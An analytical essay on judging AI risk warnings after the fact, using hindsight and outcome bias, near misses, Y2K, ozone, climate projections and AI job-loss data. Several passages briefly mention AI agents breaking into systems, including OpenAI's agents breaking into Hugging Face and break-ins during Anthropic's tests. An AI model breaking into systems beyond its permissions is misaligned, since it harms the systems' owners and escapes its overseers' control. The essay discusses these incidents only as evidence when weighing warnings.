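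A rough calculation shows how this could make a reasonable warning look exaggerated. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling students that an ending had occurred approximately doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose everyone agrees in advance that a decade has a 90% chance of passing without a disaster. If the quiet decade then doubled those odds in people's minds, they would say that calm had been about 95% likely and disaster about 5%. A forecaster who had put the risk at 10%, like everyone else, would now seem to have overstated it twofold. The true effect is probably smaller, because the endings in the experiment started with average probabilities between 6% and 44%, and likelier endings gained less.

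Fischhoff compared looking back from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost. After a quiet period, people can easily explain why nothing went wrong but struggle to picture how events might have gone differently.

### When something does happen

Hindsight bias can also make a vague warning look prescient after an accident. The laboratory evidence for this effect is better, because the bias was stronger for events that people believed had happened.

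Fischhoff asked his students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the account was to the ending. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those told that the British had won rated it 5.8 on average, and those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. All of them had read the same passage, but the ending changed which parts seemed important. Fischhoff quotes a similar observation about intelligence warnings by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

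Readers probably treat old AI warnings in the same way. Five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei remarked that something would go wrong with someone's AI system. The remark was too vague to be a forecast of that break-in, though it is tempting to read it as one now. So many people warn about AI that some of their statements will match almost any incident, and journalists will quote those afterwards. A fair judge would ask what other events would have made a warning count as correct, and how many warnings from the same period matched nothing.

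People who offer reassurance face the opposite danger. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) describes how a group of Italian scientists and a former official assessed the risk of an earthquake six days before one killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for manslaughter, basing its verdict on what Bernstein calls an "overeducated guess" about what they should have known. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists. If AI does cause a disaster, sceptics who had put the chance at 1% can expect similar treatment, even if that was a sensible estimate at the time.

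### A precaution against a 5% risk

Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance this year of an attack that would destroy its records and cost it $1 million. A separate backup costs $20,000 and would prevent the whole loss.

| Choice | Cost if no attack comes (95%) | Cost if the attack comes (5%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the backup | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Do without it | $0 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

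The hospital should buy the backup because it saves $30,000 on average. But 19 times in 20 no attack comes, and somebody can say that the hospital wasted $20,000, even though one quiet year is very weak evidence that the risk was below 5%. Even if the hospital bought the backup in ten separate years, there would be a 60% chance that it was never needed. The same reasoning can also count against a precaution. If the backup cost $80,000, it would be a bad purchase even if an attack came and the backup saved the records.

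People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 American undergraduates a set of medical decisions and told them everything relevant that the decision maker knew. In one, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had made the same decision on the same information. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers asked said that results should not affect the rating, but those seven still showed the bias.

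*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one result, so nobody could notice that the researchers were varying it. On average, people rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people said that the result should not count, and they also rated the decision higher after a success, at 1.71 against 0.96. Most of the others thought that results should count, so they might defend their ratings on principle. No group rated the decision without knowing the result, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

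Some related findings have failed to replicate. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested whether chance results affect how ethical a decision seems, and its main analysis did not find the effect that the original study reported.

In the experiment closest to the hospital's backup, Baron and Hershey told 40 students about a man who could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 if it would have paid $300. The safe choice looked worse once they knew that the risk would have paid off, and a hospital administrator is in the same position after a year without attacks. On average, the outcome of a gamble the man had declined affected ratings about half as much as the outcome of one he had taken.

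Another of their cases suggests that people may not always come to resent an unneeded precaution. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reached 20%. Even a positive X-ray would have raised the chance to only about 17%, so there was no point in doing one.

| Decision | Average rating if she had no cancer | If she had cancer |
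|---|---|---|
| Do the X-ray (negative result) | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Do no X-ray | −1.0 | −9.3 |

These 41 students approved of the useless X-ray, most strongly when the woman turned out to be healthy. They disapproved of the correct decision to skip it, especially when she had cancer. An official who rejects a useless AI regulation might likewise get little credit if nothing goes wrong and a lot of blame if something does. So outcome bias doesn't consistently favour either supporters or opponents of precautions against AI. The students weren't judging AI policy, where people also have political loyalties and money at stake.

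Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result gives some reason to suspect bad thinking when observers don't know what the decision maker knew. Outsiders are often in this position with AI companies, which keep many of their test results private. If a company released a model that soon caused serious harm, outsiders could reasonably suspect that its tests had been poor. They should revise that opinion if the company then published the tests and they were good.

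### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam debris had regularly struck shuttles during launch. Those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA managers and engineers seem to have worried less about the foam with each successful flight. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

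The same two researchers and a colleague found a similar pattern with storms, in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). People who had experienced a near miss took fewer precautions against the next threat. According to Newswise, a research news service, this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a later summary by the same team, which found that people underestimate the danger when they interpret near misses as "disasters that did not occur". In another experiment, people who heard about a near miss that had done no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard about one with vivid bad consequences.

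Real evacuations provide some contrary evidence. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and hit North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect in how people responded to the second, Fran, and did not find one. The public may therefore be more forgiving of a false alarm than the laboratory results suggest, at least when a weather service is warning of a familiar danger.

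Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes justified. An engineer who had thought that foam never came loose should worry more after the first strike, even if the shuttle landed safely, because the strike showed that the danger was real. But each later harmless strike would be mild evidence that shuttles could survive strikes, by the same reasoning that applies to a quiet year. It is a mistake to count the safe landings and ignore what the strikes revealed.

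People can read the break-ins during Anthropic's tests as disasters avoided or as warnings. A sceptic could count them among the times AI did not cause a catastrophe, but the weaknesses they exposed in the company's testing and record-keeping are more useful for estimating the risk of a worse incident. The near-miss studies described here were about hurricanes and spaceflight, so it is uncertain how the public will read such cases.

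### Which remedies work?

Asking people to ignore the outcome does little to reduce the bias. In Fischhoff's experiments, it fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding outcome bias is not enough to eliminate it, so a critic who begins with "with the benefit of hindsight" has probably not corrected for it.

Making a forecast does not protect a person's memory of it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked people who had made no forecasts what they would have predicted before Nixon's trips. These people showed about the same bias as people who had made forecasts. A written forecast helps only if people reread it. They can then check what the forecaster said, but they may still think the outcome was obvious. A fuller record would include the reasons on both sides and the evidence available at the time, so that later readers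 could see why intelligent people had disagreed.

Another common remedy is to consider the opposite, which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. In experiments, this usually reduces hindsight bias without removing it. Someone who thinks GPT-2 was obviously harmless could try to describe a plausible way for a spammer to have used it very effectively in 2020. If this is easy, the harmless outcome was less certain than it now looks, but if it is very hard, they may be right.

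Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others, which found that drawing attention to a decision maker's intentions before asking for a rating reduced outcome bias. For AI, that would mean reading a company's stated reasons for withholding a model before reading what happened next.

The surest protection is to have people judge the decision before they know the result, as Fischhoff's comparison groups did. It is too late to do this for GPT-2, since few people who could assess OpenAI's reasoning are unaware of what happened afterward. But when a developer next withholds a model, outside experts could rate the decision that week and publish their ratings. Anyone who judges the decision two years later could then compare their opinion with those ratings.

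## How can a warning be judged if people acted on it?

Experts can avoid hindsight bias by rating a precaution before anyone knows the outcome, but someone still has to decide later whether the warning behind it was right. That is hard if people acted on the warning, because their action may have removed the condition the warning depended on or prevented the harm itself.

### When the condition was not met

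A conditional prediction can be right or wrong only if its condition is met.

| | The harm comes | The harm does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Condition met | right | wrong |
| Condition never met | void | void |

People often overlook the lower left cell. An example is the researcher who warned of hospital break-ins unless a developer restricted access to its new model. If the developer restricts access and criminals break into hospitals with a different model, the warning is void, though the researcher may feel vindicated, because it was about what would happen without the restriction.

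If a warning's condition is never met, its forecast of harm can't be scored, but its forecast of the condition can. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that the condition will be met and a 50% chance of disaster if it is. If the condition is never met, the 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. A sceptic who gave the condition a 10% chance gets 0.01, which is much better, since lower scores mean more accurate forecasts. Warners who never say how likely their condition is can't be tested this way.

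Many people have warned, for example, that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. That warning depends on whether AI models make novices much better at laboratory work, which researchers can test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, attempting five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

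| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. People with AI did get further through the tasks, and on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them succeeded than people without AI. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

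The trial counts against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn novices into competent virologists within two months. It is weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because only nine people finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were far too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, is within the trial's margin of error.

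The trial doesn't settle claims about stronger models, so it neither refutes nor supports a 2025 prediction that future models would help amateurs make weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them are both improving. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

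Anthropic classes its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It classified Claude Mythos 5.1 the same way in September, and wrote that it held its view on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this view rests mostly on tests in which people tried and failed to get expert-level ideas and advice from the model. The results of such tests depend on the testers' skill.

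These classifications don't contradict the trial, which used models about a year older and measured what people did, while Anthropic judged what a model could do. One warning depends on AI helping people to make known weapons, and Anthropic considers that condition met, although most users have the model only with filters. A similar-sounding warning depends on AI replacing the experts behind new weapons. Anthropic thinks that condition has not been met, so another year without an incident would be almost no evidence against the warning.

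### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that computers would fail around the world on 1 January 2000 unless people repaired them. Organisations spent an estimated $500 billion on repairs, and hardly anything went wrong. Because people made the repairs, the warning is, strictly speaking, void. But those who had paid wanted to know whether the repairs had been necessary, and that depends on what would have happened without them.

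Quiggin wrote in the blog post *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory" when 1 January 2000 passed quietly. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". Seventeen years later, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) was still lecturing on the widespread belief that consultants had invented the problem to make money.

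The obvious comparison is with places that did little. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted, and Italy was one of his main examples. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. That November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but nothing serious happened in Italy.

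Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy did more than it seemed. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reported that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities without telling the government. When the national coordinator started to check on the utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* said that a figure of £1.6 million for the Italian government's spending was also misleading, because it covered only coordination. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) said that Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed.

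Umpleby's explanation is plausible, and part of it was known beforehand, since American officials had heard about the repairs from multinationals by November 1999. Late starters could also copy what others had learned about which machines needed attention. Quiggin answered that copying could not have helped much if, as the experts had said, somebody had to check every device separately. He also asked why, if copying did help, Australia hadn't waited and done the same.

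Another comparison is with computers that nobody had repaired. Surveys had suggested that many of the more than 23 million small businesses in the United States were not ready for 2000, but small businesses reported few problems. An official American council pointed out that more than 70% of companies had already had date failures before 2000 and had fixed them without the public noticing. Quiggin took this as evidence that most organisations could have waited for things to break, except where a system had to run without interruption. The argument is good for payrolls and invoices, but it does not show what would have happened to an unrepaired power grid.

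Some evidence also came earlier, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Consultants at Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, but nobody reported a critical one. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. A year with no critical failures is compatible with an expected number as high as three, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Scaling that up by Gartner's shares gives at most five or six critical failures for 2000, which is far from a collapse. But organisations had repaired many systems by then, so this is better evidence that they could have stopped the repairs in 1999 than that they should never have started them.

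Missing reports weaken all these comparisons. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Of the failures Umpleby describes, 80% were insignificant and 4% caused significant interruptions to service. These failures happened after the repairs had been made, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the repairs.

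The most alarming forecasts were wrong, including those of disaster in countries said to have done too little. Some repairs did prevent real failures. Even Quiggin accepts this, though he calls the problems prevented relatively minor. People still disagree about how much damage there would have been without any repairs, because nobody left the systems in a comparable country or industry unrepaired and recorded what happened.

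### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and the worst of the predicted damage has not happened.

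CFCs spread around the whole planet wherever people release them, so researchers cannot compare countries as they can for the year 2000 problem. The evidence is still better than for the year 2000 problem, because scientists can calculate what would have happened if people had not acted. They measured the chemical reactions in laboratories, and measured chlorine and ozone in the atmosphere. They trust a model built on those measurements only if it reproduces the ozone loss that actually occurred. When they run such a model with CFC production still growing, it predicts severe ozone loss over much of the world.

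| Possible comparison | Year 2000 problem | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Places that did little | Italy and small firms, though others may have made repairs for them | none, because the gases spread worldwide |
| Parts left untreated | minor systems that people fixed when they failed | CFCs already in the air, which went on destroying ozone |
| Tested model of the untreated world | none comparable | chemical models checked against measured ozone |

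The ozone warning was also easier to judge because observers could watch the predicted loss happen, both before governments acted and for years afterwards. The year 2000 problem was concentrated around a single date, and organisations did most of the repairs before it. A warning about a serious AI harm will be easier to judge if the harm begins on a small scale before anybody responds than if developers prevent every case from the start.

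Sceptics once called ozone loss a false alarm, including in a 1994 book that criticised environmental warnings. A later European review of alleged false alarms, described below, classed it as a real risk.

### Rerunning a forecast with what actually happened

Climate scientists can judge old forecasts even if people's behaviour has since changed. A climate projection combines an assumption about future emissions with a model of how the climate responds. Emissions depend on politics and economic growth, which physicists can't be expected to foresee. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, explains that a model with perfect physics would still have predicted the wrong temperature if it assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, as some did.

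Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, published in 2020, examined 17 projections that scientists had made between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected warming with the warming that followed. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. They expressed this as the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would imply:

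Implied warming = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

In the formula, 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Suppose an old model projected 1°C of warming from 2 units of forcing, and the world warmed by 0.75°C after only 1.5 units. The projection was a third too high, but the formula gives 1.85°C in both cases, so the model's estimate of the climate's response was right.

| Test | Projections consistent with observations | Inconsistent |
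|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 7 (4 too warm, 3 too cool) |
| Warming relative to forcing | 14 | 3 |

The best-known case is the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988 and presented to Congress. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because its forcing (the net heating effect of greenhouse gases and other factors) grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Critics have cited the overestimate as evidence that climate models exaggerate, but correcting for the faster forcing (1.54 / 1.27) leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

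This method can count against successful forecasts as well as excuse failed ones. Five of the seven projections that missed the temperature passed the second test, but one from 1970 that predicted the temperature well failed it. Several other models from the 1970s were too sensitive to carbon dioxide and left out other gases, so their errors partly cancelled. Checking only the outcome would not reveal that a forecaster was right for the wrong reasons.

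The rise from 10 to 14 also slightly overstates the improvement. The second test is easier to pass because uncertainty about past forcing widens the range of results that count as consistent. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change, and the average was 0.69 on both tests. The method also works badly if the assumed inputs were very different from the real ones. Hansen's lowest scenario assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000, and it failed both tests even though the same model passed the second test in his other two scenarios.

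They left a set of projections from 2007 out of the main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to distinguish the trend from natural variation. They wrote down this reason, and it would have applied equally to a projection that happened to look accurate.

To be judged the same way, an AI forecaster would have to state in advance which conditions the forecast assumes and, separately, what effect those conditions would have. Suppose somebody forecasts 400 severe AI-assisted break-ins in 2028, because they expect 2,000 criminal groups to have an unfiltered model of a certain strength and each group to carry out an average of 0.2 severe break-ins a year. Then developers tighten access, only 500 groups get such a model, and there are 90 severe break-ins. The forecast of 400 was far too high, but the same method gives 100 for 500 groups, which is close to the actual number. If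 those 500 groups had carried out only 10 severe break-ins, the forecaster would have been wrong about what criminals do with the model as well as about how many would have it.

This requires someone to count the groups with access, or at least to estimate their number without looking at the break-ins. The forecaster also has to publish the 0.2 beforehand and not change it afterwards. That number is much less reliable than those in climate physics, because heat-trapping gases work the same way every year, while criminals learn, defenders adapt and the AI models change. A rate estimated in 2026 may be useless by 2028. The method would probably work best for frequent harms such as fraud and break-ins, where researchers can check the rate against new cases every few months. It would be hard to use for a catastrophe that has never happened.

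### How common are false alarms?

If most warnings that people acted on later proved baseless, we should be suspicious of claims that action prevented a harm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 health and environmental cases that critics had described as overreactions and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

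| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, US warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the 1976 US mass vaccination against swine flu, and regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

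Four in 88 is about 5%, but that is a low estimate, because the other 84 include many undecided cases. Counting only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, the share of false alarms is 12.5%. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false alarms, it would be 36 in 88, or 41%. The list contains only cases that somebody had already called exaggerated, so none of these figures is the false-alarm rate for warnings in general.

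In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) criticised an earlier article on the same 88 cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that its criteria could label a risk "real" even if nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he thought the article had treated as facts some of the worst-case assumptions that regulators often make when they set safety limits. The Scientific Alliance, in a comment on the Cambridge Network's site, complained that the definition left out any scare that had not led to regulation. It also claimed that the review had called the supposed danger of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine undecided, but the review listed it as an alarm without regulation.

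The complaint about the definition matters for AI because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 by its own choice, so under these rules the episode could never count as a false alarm, however harmless the model was. Hansen and Tickner chose the rule because they were studying regulation, and they acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Their review is useful mainly as evidence that critics call many warnings false before enough is known to judge them, and it can't be used to estimate how many AI warnings will prove false.

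### Can "it was prevented" excuse any failed warning?

Quiggin noted that managers who paid for year 2000 repairs ran little risk, because a January without serious failures "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". Managers who recommended waiting would have saved some money but been blamed for any serious failure. Someone who issues a warning has a similar advantage, because they can claim they were right if the harm comes and can say the warning prevented it if it doesn't.

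Arithmetic shows how far a warner can excuse a period without harm by saying that people acted on the warning. Suppose a warner gives a 50% chance of harm if nobody acts, and a sceptic gives zero. People then take a precaution, and no harm follows.

| Share of the risk that the precaution removes | Warner's chance of a quiet outcome | How far the quiet outcome favours the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 to 1 |
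| Half | 75% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Nine-tenths | 95% | 1.05 to 1 |
| All of it | 100% | 1 to 1 |

A quiet outcome is never evidence for the warning, even in the last row. If the precaution were perfect, the outcome would be useless as evidence, so a claim of prevention alone can at most leave the warning as credible as it was before. To get credit for being right, the warner needs other evidence that the harm would have come. The warner also shouldn't choose the figure in the first column after the event, because it matters so much.

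A claim that a warning prevented harm needs a specific action that people took, a mechanism by which it would have stopped the harm, and a comparison that shows what happens without that action. The claim for the ozone treaty has all three. The claim that the year 2000 computer repairs prevented a disaster has the action and the mechanism, but the comparison is disputed, so it is best judged "not established".

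The swine flu programme fails the test. In 1976 the US government planned to vaccinate all Americans against a strain that had infected soldiers in New Jersey and killed one of them. The government did act, and how vaccination prevents disease is well understood. But the programme stopped after vaccinating about 40 million of roughly 200 million people, following reports that linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. The flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries that American vaccinations could not have protected, so nobody can sensibly credit the programme with preventing an epidemic. Hansen and Tickner point out that the decision may still have been reasonable given what officials knew at the time.

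OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 also fails to show that acting on a warning prevented harm, since the full model did no serious harm after its release either. To support a claim that Project Glasswing prevented attacks, Anthropic could compare software that its partners repaired with similar software that nobody repaired.

People who issue warnings should also have to stand by what they said about the response while it was under way. Eight weeks before the date, Taskforce 2000 advised people to stay out of Italy. Anyone who had endorsed that advice because they thought Italian repairs were inadequate could not fairly say in January that the repairs had saved the country, unless they had learned something new. Umpleby's account of the multinationals would justify such a change of mind, and people could have checked it by asking the utilities what they had replaced.

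Sceptics who say that a precaution was wasted also need evidence of what would have happened without it. Quiggin looked for that evidence in countries and firms that had done little. The matter would have been easier to settle if, in 1998, governments had picked a few hundred unimportant office systems at random, left them unrepaired, and counted the failures. An AI developer could do something similar with a filter against spam or petty fraud by introducing it for a random half of its users first. Nobody could responsibly do this with a filter against biological weapons, so claims about what such a filter prevented must rely on laboratory trials and on models of how people would have misused the AI.

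## When can a slow-moving harm be called absent?

Some of the harms people expect from AI would build up over years, such as job losses or a decline in public trust as machine-written text spreads. A break-in, by contrast, happens on a particular day, even if nobody discovers it for months. Critics who say a gradual harm has not happened may be right, but it may also have begun on a scale too small to detect yet.

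Early job losses from AI are small compared with an economy's ordinary ups and downs, and they appear in official statistics weeks or years late. When the numbers change, AI may not be the cause. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, points out that monthly jobs figures record what happened but don't explain why. If nobody agreed beforehand how large a loss would count, either side can choose a threshold after seeing the figures.

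### One to five years

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Dario Amodei's forecast, made in a May 2025 interview, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". The article appeared on 28 May 2025, so the forecast period runs from 28 May 2026 to 28 May 2030. As of early December 2026, the forecast is still open because more than three years of that period remain.

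Only about six months of the four-year window have passed. Someone who gave the forecast a 50% chance of coming true, spread evenly over the four years, should now give it about 47%.

Amodei gave no probability and did not define "entry-level". He also predicted two events that need not happen together. Half of junior office jobs could disappear while unemployment stayed low, if young people found other work or stopped looking. Unemployment could also reach 10% without AI, as it did after the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

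Amodei repeated the range of one to five years in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Taken literally, this second forecast runs until January 2031, but it doesn't extend the first. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Amodei's emphasis then changed. In May he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people might do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

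### What unemployment figures can show

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported on 4 December that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. This figure comes out within days of the month's end, and it would reveal a harm as large as the one Amodei described. A steady climb from about 4% in May 2025 to 10% five years later would have brought unemployment to about 5.8% by November 2026, so that hasn't happened. A sudden climb is still possible. The Axios article described business leaders noticing the savings "almost overnight" and replacing workers en masse, in which case the figures would look normal until shortly before the harm.

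The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. The American labour force shrank by 1 million over the year to November, possibly because of retirement and study as well as discouragement. If all of the missing million had counted as unemployed, in a labour force of roughly 170 million, the rate would have been noticeably higher, at about 4.6%, but still far below 10%.

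Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, reports economists' view that the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady may now be close to zero. Anyone who judged November's loss of 6,000 jobs against the job growth of earlier years would be using the wrong baseline.

Researchers can look for smaller effects by comparing workers whose jobs AI could affect with workers whose jobs it could not. Economists call the first group "exposed" to AI, which is a different use of the word from exposure as the time during which a harm was possible. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from Stanford, reports that unemployment after 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Somebody who looked only at the most exposed workers might blame AI for the rise.

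In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a similar comparison and found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. They estimated that they could have detected a difference of roughly one percentage point. If exposed workers had suffered something like the Great Recession, with their unemployment doubling from 3% to 6%, they should have seen it in the comparison. If the most exposed tenth of all workers had lost their jobs, unemployment would have risen to 43% in the exposed quarter and 13% nationwide.

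Their main estimate averages the whole period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which dilutes any recent change. If unemployment among exposed workers had risen by three percentage points, but only in the last of those three or so years, the average would have risen by about one point, which is barely detectable. A chart of the monthly figures might still have shown the rise.

In 2025, the Brookings Institution and the Budget Lab at Yale looked instead for changes in the mix of occupations Americans work in. They found the labour market broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that AI had not yet automated jobs at scale, but the mix could stay almost unchanged even if an occupation lost junior posts.

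### Young workers

The clearest signs of harm are among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10%. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that one in five of the exposed jobs disappeared. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

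Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Massenkoff and McCrory explain that this can easily fail to show up in unemployment figures, because people looking for their first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record, and some give up or go back to studying. Looking directly at hiring, they found that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant.

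Earlier versions of the payroll study emphasised a different measure, which adjusted for changes at individual firms and gave a decline of 13% in July 2025. Comparing that with the new 19% would overstate how fast the gap had grown. The researchers avoided this by recalculating the earlier figure with the new method, which gave 15%. If the gap kept widening by four points every eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That would be a serious loss, but less than half, even if we accept these workers as a stand-in for the entry-level employees in Amodei's prediction.

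It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, while other critics pointed to remote work and overhiring by technology firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. They also found that it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it emerged before ChatGPT, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records.

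The Stanford review offers a sensible compromise. AI models could do little in 2022, so other causes probably explain the first fall in hiring. By 2024 the models were better and more firms used them, so AI is a more plausible cause of what followed.

### Layoffs and business use

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The bank published the total on 1 December, so the count is only about a month behind. It includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it misses teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. It can also be too high, since a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many people during the pandemic.

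An early verdict can depend heavily on the month, as a similar count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas shows. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, the fewest of the year. A journalist relying on the latest monthly figure could have reported in June that Amodei's forecast was starting to come true and in November that it had failed.

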